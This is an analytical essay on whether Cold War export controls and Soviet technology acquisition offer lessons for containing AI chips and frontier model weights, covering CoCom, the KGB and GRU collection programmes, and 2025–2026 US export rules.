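# What Cold War Technology Acquisition Suggests About Containing Frontier AI Model Weights

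## What model weights are, and what the Cold War comparison can show

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies kept a joint embargo on selling militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union bought, copied and stole what the embargo withheld. Today the United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the companies that build the most capable AI models are trying to stop thieves, including foreign intelligence services, from copying those models. People debating these protections often compare them to the Cold War embargo. The value of that comparison depends a good deal on how closely a model's weights, which are a file of numbers, resemble embargoed goods such as machine tools.

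### Weights, training, inference and chips

A finished AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a very large set of numbers. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, calls these numbers parameters and defines them as learned values that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Most parameters are weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) uses "weights" more loosely for all the learned numbers, as is common.

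During training, developers feed the model enormous quantities of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the weights until the model predicts that data well. Inference means running the trained model to answer a question or do a job. Both need compute, or processing power, most of which comes from specialised chips. These are usually graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at the same time. High-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, keeps it supplied with data. Very few firms can make such hardware. According to USCC, the Dutch company ASML is the only producer of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

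Training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). A thief who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Besides chips to run it on, the thief needs the model's architecture, the structure that existed before training began. The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorize, and an attacker might be able to infer it from the weights themselves. RAND therefore describes weights as the "crown jewels" of an AI company.

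Half a cent is the price of only one short exchange, though. A state that wanted to run a stolen model for millions of users, or as thousands of software agents at once, would need a great many chips. The two present efforts are therefore connected, because a rival with fewer chips can do less with stolen weights.

RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Some developers publish their models' weights on purpose. Once anyone can download such an open-weight model, guarding the developer's own copy achieves nothing. The security question therefore concerns closed models, and above all frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time.

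### Why a state would want to deny them

AI is a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. A model that helps a programmer repair faulty code can also help an intelligence service find faults to exploit. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The department cited, among other grounds, an unacceptable risk of diversion (the passing of a controlled item to a forbidden user) to military intelligence in countries including China and Russia. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

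Anthropic complied under protest. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that the government had seen evidence of only a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. Commerce lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The episode lasted less than three weeks, but by Mayer Brown's reading it was the first time Commerce had treated a model itself as controlled technology, and remote use of it as an export. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had extended export controls to weights, but the Trump administration had declined to enforce it.

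China has begun to move in the same direction. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets a customer's software query a model running on the developer's machines. Beijing would thus let foreigners use a model without letting them have a copy, a distinction that Washington's June order did not make.

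The argument for denying chips is a little different, because training and running any model takes chips. A country short of them can train fewer models and run each one less widely, whether it built the model or stole it. The political scientists Lind and Mastanduno, who compare the old embargo with the new controls in *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), say the Biden administration aimed to keep China from obtaining or producing advanced chips. It therefore restricted chips, chip designs, design software and manufacturing equipment, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese firms had until then been able to buy in bulk.

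### CoCom and its successor

The institution behind the Cold War embargo was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The fullest early description is *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which did research for the US Congress. The United States, Britain and France conceived the committee in private talks, which the Berlin crisis and the first Soviet atomic bomb made urgent. Negotiators settled the framework in November 1949, and CoCom began work on January 1, 1950 with seven members: the three founders, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. CoCom had 17 members after Australia joined in April 1989. Mastanduno, in an earlier essay, lists them as all of NATO except Iceland,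 plus Japan and Australia.

No treaty bound the committee's members. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that a written understanding had ever existed, and thought a gentlemen's agreement more likely. Delegates met secretly in continuous session in Paris and decided unanimously which arms, nuclear materials and dual-use goods to withhold. Members had no legal obligation to follow these decisions, and the committee had no power to punish those that didn't.

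American aid held the arrangement together at first. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe totaled about $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade exceeded the aid, which reduced American leverage. Members still stayed for another four decades, which suggests they saw some use in the committee beyond pleasing the United States.

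The allies also targeted China. During the Korean War they set up a sister body, ChinCom, whose restrictions on China and North Korea were for a time harsher than those on the Soviet Union. The members dropped the extra restrictions in 1957.

After the Cold War, the 17 member governments agreed in The Hague on November 16, 1993 to end CoCom, and it ceased to exist on March 31, 1994. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history of its origins, governments agreed to create it in December 1995, and 33 countries, including Russia, completed its founding in July 1996. Its members, now 42, keep a common control list of weapons and dual-use goods and tell one another about their exports. The arrangement names no target country, and members cannot block one another's sales. Each government decides for itself, a principle the Congressional Research Service calls national discretion in *Military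 Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*. China is not a member, and Lind and Mastanduno report that Russia has obstructed updates to the list and used the exchange of information to gather intelligence. This makes Wassenaar an unpromising place for controls aimed at China, and the United States has gone outside it, acting alone or with a few allies at a time.

### Objects, records and know-how

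"Technology" covers things that leak in very different ways, and the best-known breach of the embargo involved three of them. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg Våpenfabrik, a Norwegian state company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to cut quieter propellers for submarines. The machines were objects, while the software that controlled them was a record, meaning information that anybody can copy, like a blueprint. The buyers also drew on what the suppliers' people knew. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the suppliers were still updating and tuning the software at Soviet sites between 1982 and 1984.

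American officials came to regard the last of these as the most valuable. The Bucy Report of 1976, on which the Defense Department later based a list of critical technologies, stated, "Technology is not science and it is not products." The report defined technology as the specific know-how needed to design and manufacture a product. On that view, the Soviet Union could receive a machine, and even its drawings, without acquiring the technology.

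AI chips and weights fit this scheme unevenly. The table compares them with three Cold War items. Its entries are judgements, and the times in the last column are order-of-magnitude estimates.

| | Free to copy? | Loss visible? | Works without its makers? | Obsolete after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milling machine | No. A copy needs a factory. | Theft, yes. Resale after a lawful sale, often not. | In part. It needs setting up, software and spare parts. | A decade or more |
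| Blueprint | Almost | No. The original stays where it was. | No. Builders must supply what the drawing omits. | Several years |
| Production know-how | No. People have to teach it. | When an expert emigrates, yes. When one talks, no. | No. It consists of the makers' skill. | Slowly, as methods change |
| AI chip | No. A copy needs an advanced chip plant. | As for the milling machine | Largely, given software and a data centre | A few years |
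| Weights file | Almost | Only if someone notices the copying | Yes, given chips and the architecture | About a year at the frontier, longer for many uses |

AI chips resemble milling machines in that somebody must make, ship and install them, and authorities tend to lose track of both after the first sale. Galeev and Sastry write that CoCom often failed to track goods after they left the factory, and they quote two present-day researchers who say the US export control agency does not know where exported AI chips are. The history of smuggled machine tools should therefore be a fair guide to chip smuggling.

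A weights file has no close Cold War equivalent. Like a blueprint, it can be copied while the original stays in place, but the copy is the working product rather than instructions for building it. The nearest equivalent is ordinary computer software, which CoCom also controlled and which also ran only on suitable machines. But software was a minor part of what the Soviet Union lacked, whereas a weights file holds most of what its developer spent a great deal of money to create.

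Frontier models' size and rapid obsolescence both help the defender. The models take up terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to spot or prevent. They also age quickly. GPT-4 was at the frontier in 2023 but no longer was by 2026, so a thief who wants to keep up with the frontier has to keep stealing. A stolen model does not become harmless as it ages, however. If it could write working attack code on the day of the theft, it can still do so two years later, although defenders may have fixed many of the flaws it would exploit by then.

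### Three quantities, and the one nobody can observe

The Cold War history is useful for AI only if it yields figures for how long controls delayed acquisition, what share of technology leaked despite them, and how much they cost the side that imposed them.

The delay caused by controls is easy to confuse with the West's lead time. Suppose the West fielded a capability in year W and the Soviet Union fielded it in year S. The lead is S minus W. If the Soviet Union would have fielded it in year U without controls, the delay is S minus U. If Soviet industry would have been slow in any case, controls might account for only one year of a ten-year lead, or none of it.

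The best-known leakage figures use the wrong denominator for judging a control. In 1982 the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, said that Soviet intelligence services had obtained some 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviet Union had acquired. That is a share of what the Soviets got, but judging a control requires knowing how much of what they wanted stayed out of reach.

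The burdens of containment include lost export sales, pay for officials and guards, and quarrels among allies. For AI, they also include interrupted service, which Anthropic's customers experienced in June 2026.

The main limit of the comparison is that historians can look up S and W but not U, because nobody can observe a Soviet Union that faced no controls. Lind and Mastanduno concede that the embargo's effect is difficult to separate from other causes of the Soviet lag. They think the most important of these was an economy that could not absorb and spread the foreign technology it did get. Philip Hanson, whose study of the subject they treat as authoritative, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. Galeev and Sastry go further and say that CoCom "for all intents and purposes" worked, although they also call its results mixed. Part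 of the disagreement is about the embargo's goals. It clearly failed to stop the Soviet Union from becoming a first-rank military rival, but it may well have helped keep the country some years behind in electronics.

The Soviet chemical industry provides indirect evidence about U. Its plants imported Western equipment, and the exporters supplied operating instructions, but by Hanson's account the industry remained dependent on foreign technology. If a sector lagged even when it could buy technology, then a lag in a sector that could not buy it is only weak evidence that the embargo was the cause. Such evidence can set an upper limit on plausible estimates of delay, but it cannot measure the delay.

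Even a firm figure for the Soviet Union would need adjusting for China. Galeev and Sastry point out that Soviet-made computers rarely left the Eastern bloc, whereas China sells technology to the world, has recruited specialists from ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. If the Soviet economy's own failings caused much of the lag credited to the embargo, we should expect the same controls to delay China less.

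## How the Soviet Union chose and collected Western technology

The Soviet Union recorded both what it wanted from the West and what it got. Weapons designers requested Western equipment and documents, a commission in Moscow approved and funded the requests, and officials noted which ones the spies and trade representatives had filled. In 1981 a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, began passing such records to French intelligence. Much of what outsiders know about the system comes from figures the US government released in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985).

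### One request, from design bureau to annual report

In the early 1980s the Soviet electronics ministry wanted a memory-chip tester made by Xincom, part of the American company Fairchild. A chip plant has to test its chips to sort good ones from bad. Soviet engineers could also use the machine to study Western chips they hoped to copy.

Requests like this mostly came from design bureaus, the institutes that developed Soviet weapons and equipment. Soviet rules required designers to compare every major project with the best Western technology before approval and again during development, so they had regular chances to notice what they lacked. They may also have had little reason to limit their requests. Hanson's *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin* describes how Soviet enterprises pressed for legal imports of foreign machinery, because domestic suppliers tended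 to deliver late and neglect quality, and because planners who approved an import also provided the money for it. Top planners had to ration these imports because foreign currency was scarce.

The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials as the VPK, did that job for military requests. Its members included the ministers of nine defence industries, and it handled requests from 12. Each request it approved became a "requirement", which described the item, gave it a priority code and a spending limit, and assigned one or more agencies to get it. Requirements also listed the Western firms, and sometimes the people, that had the item.

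The requirement for the Xincom tester covered a sample machine and its documents. It carried the code B-I, for items that would greatly reduce the time and cost of producing new weapons. The spending limit was 4.5 million rubles, or about $12.6 million at the rate the American paper uses for such purchases. That was 26 times the limit for parts of a cruise missile's computer memory, even though those parts had the top code, A-I. The ministry also wanted testers in quantity for its production lines, which may explain the difference.

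The VPK gave the job to both the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. The ministry ran hundreds of trading organisations and firms around the world and specialised in equipment for making microelectronics, while the KGB could use agents. The tester reached the Soviet Union, but it is unclear from the published account which of them obtained it.

Acquisitions went to the State Committee for Science and Technology, which distributed them and monitored their use. *Moscow's Technology Parasites* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1984) describes a unit within the committee, the Technical Center, that acted as a clearing house for both the requests and the material that came back. Soviet engineers copied the tester's design concepts into their own machine, which by the American account saved them several hundred man-years of work.

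Each ministry then evaluated what it had received. The VPK combined these evaluations into an annual report that gave the number of documents and samples obtained, the requirements satisfied and the rubles saved. The report went to the head of the government and the Communist Party's Central Committee, with copies to the collectors' headquarters. The ministries were therefore reporting their own success to their superiors.

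### The collectors

The KGB's Directorate T handled scientific and technical intelligence. Gus Weiss, who worked on technology losses at the US National Security Council and read Vetrov's documents, writes in *Duping the Soviets* that the leadership created the directorate in 1970. It had about 1,000 officers, but only about 300 were abroad. Those 300 were known as Line X, and most had scientific training. They typically posed as science attachés, trade officials or members of academic exchanges.

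Reading the 1,000 as a count of spies in the field makes Line X seem more than three times its actual size. The figure is also easy to confuse with an estimate in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* that at least 1,000 of the 2,800 registered Eastern bloc diplomats were intelligence agents at any given time in the 1980s. Those agents worked for several countries' services, and not all of them worked on technology.

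The GRU, the military intelligence service, expected all of its roughly 1,500 officers abroad to collect scientific information, rather than relying on a separate corps of science specialists. Most of these officers had technical backgrounds. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the GRU filled about ten times as many requirements as the KGB for the communications equipment ministry, five times as many for the missile ministry, and twice as many for the ministry in charge of nuclear weapons. It attributed this to the GRU's bolder methods, better choice of cover jobs and better understanding of what industry wanted. The GRU's size probably helped too, since it had five officers abroad for each one in Line X, although the GRU officers also had other duties.

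Both services passed some requirements to their East European counterparts, and those of East Germany, Poland and Hungary did especially well. Western officials and companies were less wary of East Europeans, and some countries, including the United States, let them travel more freely. Moscow rewarded the help with economic concessions, and the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) describes the East European services as "liberally paid". CIA analysts cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine's 1984 article thought Moscow also used these services to keep any Soviet defence ministry from depending on a single channel.

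The intelligence services, including the East European ones, helped fill 60 to 70 percent of the requirements that the programme satisfied. The trade ministry helped fill about 15 percent, and the Academy of Sciences and two state committees, which worked mainly in the open, helped fill about 20 percent. The shares overlap because several agencies sometimes contributed to the same requirement.

Soviet evaluators judged only 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements most significant for military research, or 175 to 350 from 1976 to 1980. The intelligence services met about 90 percent of these. The 1984 magazine article attributes about 70 percent to the KGB and GRU, and the East Europeans' contribution may explain the difference.

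According to the CIA, the State Committee for Science and Technology turned to the intelligence services when it could not get something by open or legal means. The spies' 90 percent share of the most valuable items is partly a result of this division of labour, so it does not by itself show that spying worked better than buying or reading.

### Single samples and whole production lines

The VPK programme mostly sought single machines, blueprints and components for engineers to study and copy. A separate trade diversion programme sought production equipment in quantity, for direct use in factories. The Ministry of Foreign Trade ran this second programme through its Main Engineering and Technical Administration, which intelligence officers largely staffed and managed. The office grew from about 12 people in 1970 to about 70 in 1983, and a department under it had more than 100. Western dealers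 arranged many of the purchases. Purchases in one year of the early 1970s included 99 diffusion furnaces, which chip plants use to treat silicon wafers.

The two programmes shared customers, officers and sometimes products, as the Xincom tester shows, but they posed different problems for the West. A single sample could be enough for engineers to copy, so a defence that stopped nine attempts out of ten might still fail. Stopping such thefts was mainly a job for counterintelligence and company security. A factory, however, needs dozens of furnaces, so export controls that keep out half of them reduce what it can make.

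Weight security and chip controls differ in the same way. One stolen copy of a weights file provides the whole model, whereas a large data centre needs thousands of chips. Weight security therefore has to meet a much stricter standard than chip controls do.

It also affects which Soviet numbers are relevant, because all the published success rates concern the VPK programme. There is no record of how much equipment Soviet factories requested but never received through the diversion programme, which the Office of the Secretary of Defense thought was probably far larger in money terms.

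### How much of the list was filled

In the late 1970s the VPK reserved about half a billion rubles (roughly $1.4 billion) a year for purchases. Collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements in total between 1976 and 1980. In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements each year. Collectors filled about a third of these each year, wholly or in part, and the rest stayed on the list. The number of requirements grew by about 15 percent a year, enough to double in five years.

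These figures are consistent with one another. Satisfying 3,500 requirements in five years means 700 a year, a third of 2,100. A list of 2,100 in 1978, growing at 15 percent a year, would have reached about 3,700 by 1982. The figures probably come from a single set of accounts, which may still be inaccurate.

Weiss gives a very different success rate: Line X fulfilled two-thirds to three-quarters of its collection requirements. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, by an expert panel that reviewed US export controls, gives a third figure, putting the 3,500 requirements satisfied in 1976–80 at 50 percent of the total.

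Timing may explain part of the conflict. If collectors filled a third of the outstanding requirements every year and the rest stayed on the list, they would fill 56 percent of any one year's requirements within two years and 70 percent within three. An annual rate of one-third is thus compatible with an eventual rate in Weiss's range. In practice the eventual rate would be somewhat lower, because the hardest requirements would stay on the list longest. Weiss was also describing only Line X, whereas the other two figures cover every collector, and he does not say what period he had in mind or whether he counted partial successes.

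The published evidence can't settle the matter, but the Soviet Union probably got at least half of what the VPK asked for eventually, often after waiting more than a year. Quoting only the one-third figure makes Western defences look stronger than they were.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense took the two-thirds of the list that went unfilled as a strong sign that Western security, counterintelligence and export controls were having an effect. They probably were, but a request could also fail because the spending limit was too low or the collectors were busy with something else. American officials saw the growth of the list as a sign of both continued dependence on the West and rising expectations among Soviet users. If a design bureau had little to lose by asking, as Hanson's account of civilian imports suggests, that alone may explain some of the growth.

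We know more about what got through. About 70 percent of the acquisitions that the Soviets judged most significant were probably under some form of Western government control. The National Academies panel noted that the share was much the same in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. Tighter rules did not visibly push Soviet collectors towards uncontrolled goods. (The panel applied the 70 percent to everything the Soviets acquired and dropped the "probably", a good example of how these figures harden as people repeat them.)

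Much of what the collectors acquired went unused. Between 1976 and 1980 they obtained more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and over 400,000 documents. Soviet military projects used about half of the equipment and a fifth of the documents.

### How far to trust the figures

The National Academies panel warned that the officials who wrote the Soviet reports may have inflated the programme's successes to impress their superiors. The American paper also says that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate savings, but it still calls the savings estimates conservative, partly because they left out capital costs.

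The available figures cannot show whether the programme saved more than it cost. The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion rubles in research costs in 1976–80, but they counted each saving only in the year of the acquisition, so the total leaves out any savings in later years. If the VPK reserved half a billion rubles in each of those years, it set aside 2.5 billion, but the reserve was a ceiling and the VPK may have spent less.

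The claim that more than 5,000 military research projects a year "benefited" is weaker still. Only about a hundred projects a year changed their technical approach because of Western material, and several hundred were new. For several thousand others, the benefit was a higher "technical level", a phrase that could cover almost any improvement. The requirements deserve more trust because they were working instructions to collectors, and nobody gained by listing an item that industry did not want.

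The American government had its own reasons for publishing the paper. In 1984 Senator William Proxmire complained of "feeble export controls", and a year later the paper called for strict control of key dual-use products. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger released it on September 18, 1985, with thousands of copies intended for defence contractors, foreign governments and others. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent early copies to a Senate aide and to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank (*Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates*, 1985). He hinted that the CIA had prepared the paper, telling recipients that they might find "the graphics and style familiar".

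Still, officials told each other much the same thing as they told the public. A secret intelligence estimate from 1983, reproduced in the National Intelligence Council's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* (1984), called the acquisition programme "a major factor" in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers. This is only modest support for the public paper, since both may draw on Vetrov's documents. The estimate's analysts were also franker about the limits of their assessment, listing the future contribution of technology transfer among the things they found difficult to forecast.

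## How agreed control lists worked, and what exists for AI

CoCom's members agreed on lists of technology they would not sell, while the VPK kept a list of the Western technology it wanted. The United States has detailed rules on AI chips, but it writes them largely on its own. Since November 2026, its control list has had no entry for model weights.

### Listing, licensing and exceptions

CoCom added an item to its control list only if every member agreed. The members aimed to restrict technology that mattered to Soviet military power and to leave other trade alone. Each government wrote the agreed items into its own export rules, and a company that wanted to sell one to the Soviet bloc applied for a licence from its own government, not from CoCom. Decisions applied to all members at the same time, which was meant to stop exporters in one country from profiting from another's restraint.

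A government that favoured a sale could ask the committee for an exception. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it had to show that the item had become militarily insignificant or that military use was improbable. Any member could veto the request, and the United States did so most often, according to Marks in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*. A single member that opposed controlling an item could also keep it off the list.

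The difficulty was judging military use in advance. During the détente of the 1970s, the Nixon administration allowed the American company Bryant Grinder to sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. Ball bearings are used in all kinds of civilian machinery, but very precise ones are also used in the gyroscopes that guide missiles. According to Lind and Mastanduno, the machines likely helped the Soviet Union improve the guidance of its ballistic missiles.

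Exceptions ran into the thousands each year during détente. A long list of dual-use goods needs some way to let harmless sales through, so the number alone doesn't prove that the embargo was failing. But one government's requests encouraged others to ask. As Washington sought more exceptions, so did its partners, and some governments stopped asking permission. French officials defended one forbidden sale of milling machines partly by arguing that détente was "in vogue" and that CoCom "did not work very well". Toshiba Machine made its own illegal sale after learning of the French one.

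### From products to know-how

The Bucy Report of 1976 argued that know-how mattered more than products, and it led the Defense Department to draw up a Military Critical Technologies List later in the decade. The list covered fifteen broad areas, including computer networking, software, sensors, advanced optics, underwater systems and directed energy (weapons such as lasers).

American controls grew after this change, although in principle it could have shortened the embargo list. If owning a computer teaches the buyer little about how to build one, the West can sell computers and guard its factory methods. But civilian exports became harder to separate from military ones. An official can ask whether a particular computer is going to a bank or to a missile institute, but the skill of making chips serves both. The Bucy Report also did not favour selling computers freely. It held that even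 their commercial use would improve the "cultural preparedness" of the Soviets to exploit advanced technology. One could say that of almost any modern product, so it is a poor guide to what should stay off a list.

Today's controls on chipmaking equipment and design software rest on similar reasoning, because China would not need to buy advanced chips if it could make its own.

### Do control lists always grow?

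Lind and Mastanduno see the turn to know-how as part of a general pattern in which control lists start small and then expand. Civilian industry supports military power, so officials keep finding more goods that matter. Presidents also use export controls to punish an adversary's behaviour, and politicians gain by accusing officials of being too lax.

The Soviet Union equipped its Kama River truck plant with Western machinery that American officials had considered non-strategic. In 1979 trucks from the plant turned up in the units that invaded Afghanistan, and members of Congress who distrusted détente publicised the fact. Such episodes taught officials that refusing a licence was safer than granting one. After the invasion, the United States pressed its partners to tighten restrictions on personal computers, even common commercial models. The Defense Department still insisted on those controls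 in the 1980s when, as the *Economist* pointed out, anybody could buy the machines "at a thousand different places".

They argue that enforcement weakens as a control list grows, because officials have more applications to judge and allies lose patience with restrictions that cost them sales. Their best evidence is the 1960s, when the United States generally deferred to its partners' wish for a narrow embargo on militarily significant goods. CoCom worked reasonably well in that decade and ran into serious trouble in the next two.

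But as the length of the list changed, the arms race also came to depend more on advanced technology, and members sought far more exceptions. Governments had also allowed the sales in the Bryant Grinder and Kama River cases, which suggests that a short list or a generous exceptions policy can let through something important. Lind and Mastanduno emphasise the opposite problem.

Export controls seem to expand in crises and contract when relations improve. Marks describes how American controls began to loosen with a new export law in 1969, tightened sharply after the invasion of Afghanistan, and loosened again under Reagan. In 1983 the United States moved China, which it had once treated more harshly than the Soviet Union, into the same licensing group as its West European allies, although the most sensitive goods still needed individual approval.

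Marks also makes the stronger claim that the embargo as a whole played a critical part in the West's victory. His evidence is that visitors after 1989 thought Russia resembled the America of the early 1950s, but central planning could explain that just as well. He is more convincing when he argues that officials could enforce the embargo at all because the Soviet Union and China chose to trade little with the West, which left fewer shipments to watch.

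### American rules for other countries' exports

Because CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, Washington could not always get the controls it wanted. It could then turn to re-export rules, which apply American law to goods that foreign companies make with American parts or technology. One of these rules, the Foreign Direct Product Rule, dates from 1959 and is now central to the chip controls.

The worst quarrel over such rules was about a planned pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and extended them to foreign companies. European governments told their firms to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, normally one of Reagan's closest allies, said, "We have been deeply wounded by a friend." Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the embargo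 had almost no effect on the Soviet Union.

The pipeline dispute is better evidence about sanctions than about controls on military technology. The United States was using export law to punish the Soviet Union for events in Poland, a purpose CoCom's members had never agreed to.

Re-export rules are more powerful now, because almost every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment or software. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over advanced lithography machines made abroad, however little American content they had. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands agreed to limit its exports to China only "under significant duress". Japan balked at adding chemicals to the controls. When the United States complained about ASML's sales of older machines, the Dutch government declined to get involved. This resistance fell well short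 of the open defiance in the pipeline dispute, since the Dutch did accept limits on their most advanced machines.

### The chip rules as they stand

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, introduced broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and has revised them repeatedly. In October 2023 it adjusted the performance thresholds, because companies had found ways around the first ones, and required licences for exports to 43 more countries. In December 2024 it added controls on high-bandwidth memory and 24 types of chipmaking equipment. In 2025 the Trump administration restricted chip-design software and the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. By August it was allowing both again, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals.

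The most advanced American chips remain off limits to China, but in January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and BIS still presumes denial for shipments to China from third countries. Chips made in Taiwan therefore have to pass through the United States, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff on them.

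By May 11, 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that the sellers had asked for, according to a congressional report described in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). These figures count permissions rather than sales. China then restricted imports. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November for Chinese approval, and Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them to China. Nvidia gave no reason, but China's import limits on this class of chip may have become tighter than US export limits.

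The latest change concerns chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Until November 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent computing power from an overseas data centre, such as one in Malaysia, with chips it could not buy. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, requires a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will supply significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. Recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers and social media users see, are exempt.

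Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. This equals roughly 760 H200 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster on paper.

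The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. BIS also said it would consider import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Those governments face the kind of threat that angered Europeans in the pipeline dispute.

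In September 2025, Lind and Mastanduno thought the controls were likely to grow further. Since then, as in the Cold War, the controls have moved in both directions. The rule on remote access fits their argument well, coming amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. But the administration also relaxed the rule on the H200. And it has suspended until January 10, 2027 a rule that would extend restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, as set out in BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

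### The control on weights that never took effect

Every item on the American control list has a classification number. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule created one for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Meta's largest open-weight model of 2024 was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of that threshold.

The entry exempted any model whose weights were public, whatever its size. Commerce judged that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also gives a practical reason, which is that nobody can contain the spread of weights once a developer has published them. A further exemption covered closed models less capable than the best open-weight one, on the reasoning that an adversary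 has no use for a stolen model when a better one is free.

American law had contained a similar idea since 1979, when it began requiring licensing officials to consider whether a buyer could get an item elsewhere. The controls on personal computers would have been hard to justify under that test. Applied to weights, the test made the control's reach depend on what other developers, including Chinese ones, released. The control would have covered only closed models stronger than the best open-weight model, so some would have dropped out each time somebody published a stronger one.

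BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, among the provisions that BIS formally removed in November 2026. The removal has limited bearing on theft, because a licence requirement governs what the owner does with the weights, and a thief would not apply for a licence. A company like Anthropic already has strong commercial reasons not to hand its weights to a Chinese buyer, so the entry would mainly have affected which foreign data centres could hold copies and which foreign employees could handle them.

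### Is answering a prompt an export?

The directive Anthropic received on June 12, 2026 was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. None had been as broad as the one to Anthropic.

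Commerce cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence and a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported capabilities gave Commerce factual grounds for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement based on that concern. On June 26 Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5. It ended the directive after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

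The letter raised a legal question that will outlast it, which is whether a model is exported when a customer abroad uses it. Sending a weights file to a server abroad would be an export in the ordinary sense. Letting a foreign employee in San Francisco work with the file would probably be a "deemed export", because American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export to that person's country. But a customer in Toronto who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the weights, the architecture or the source code.

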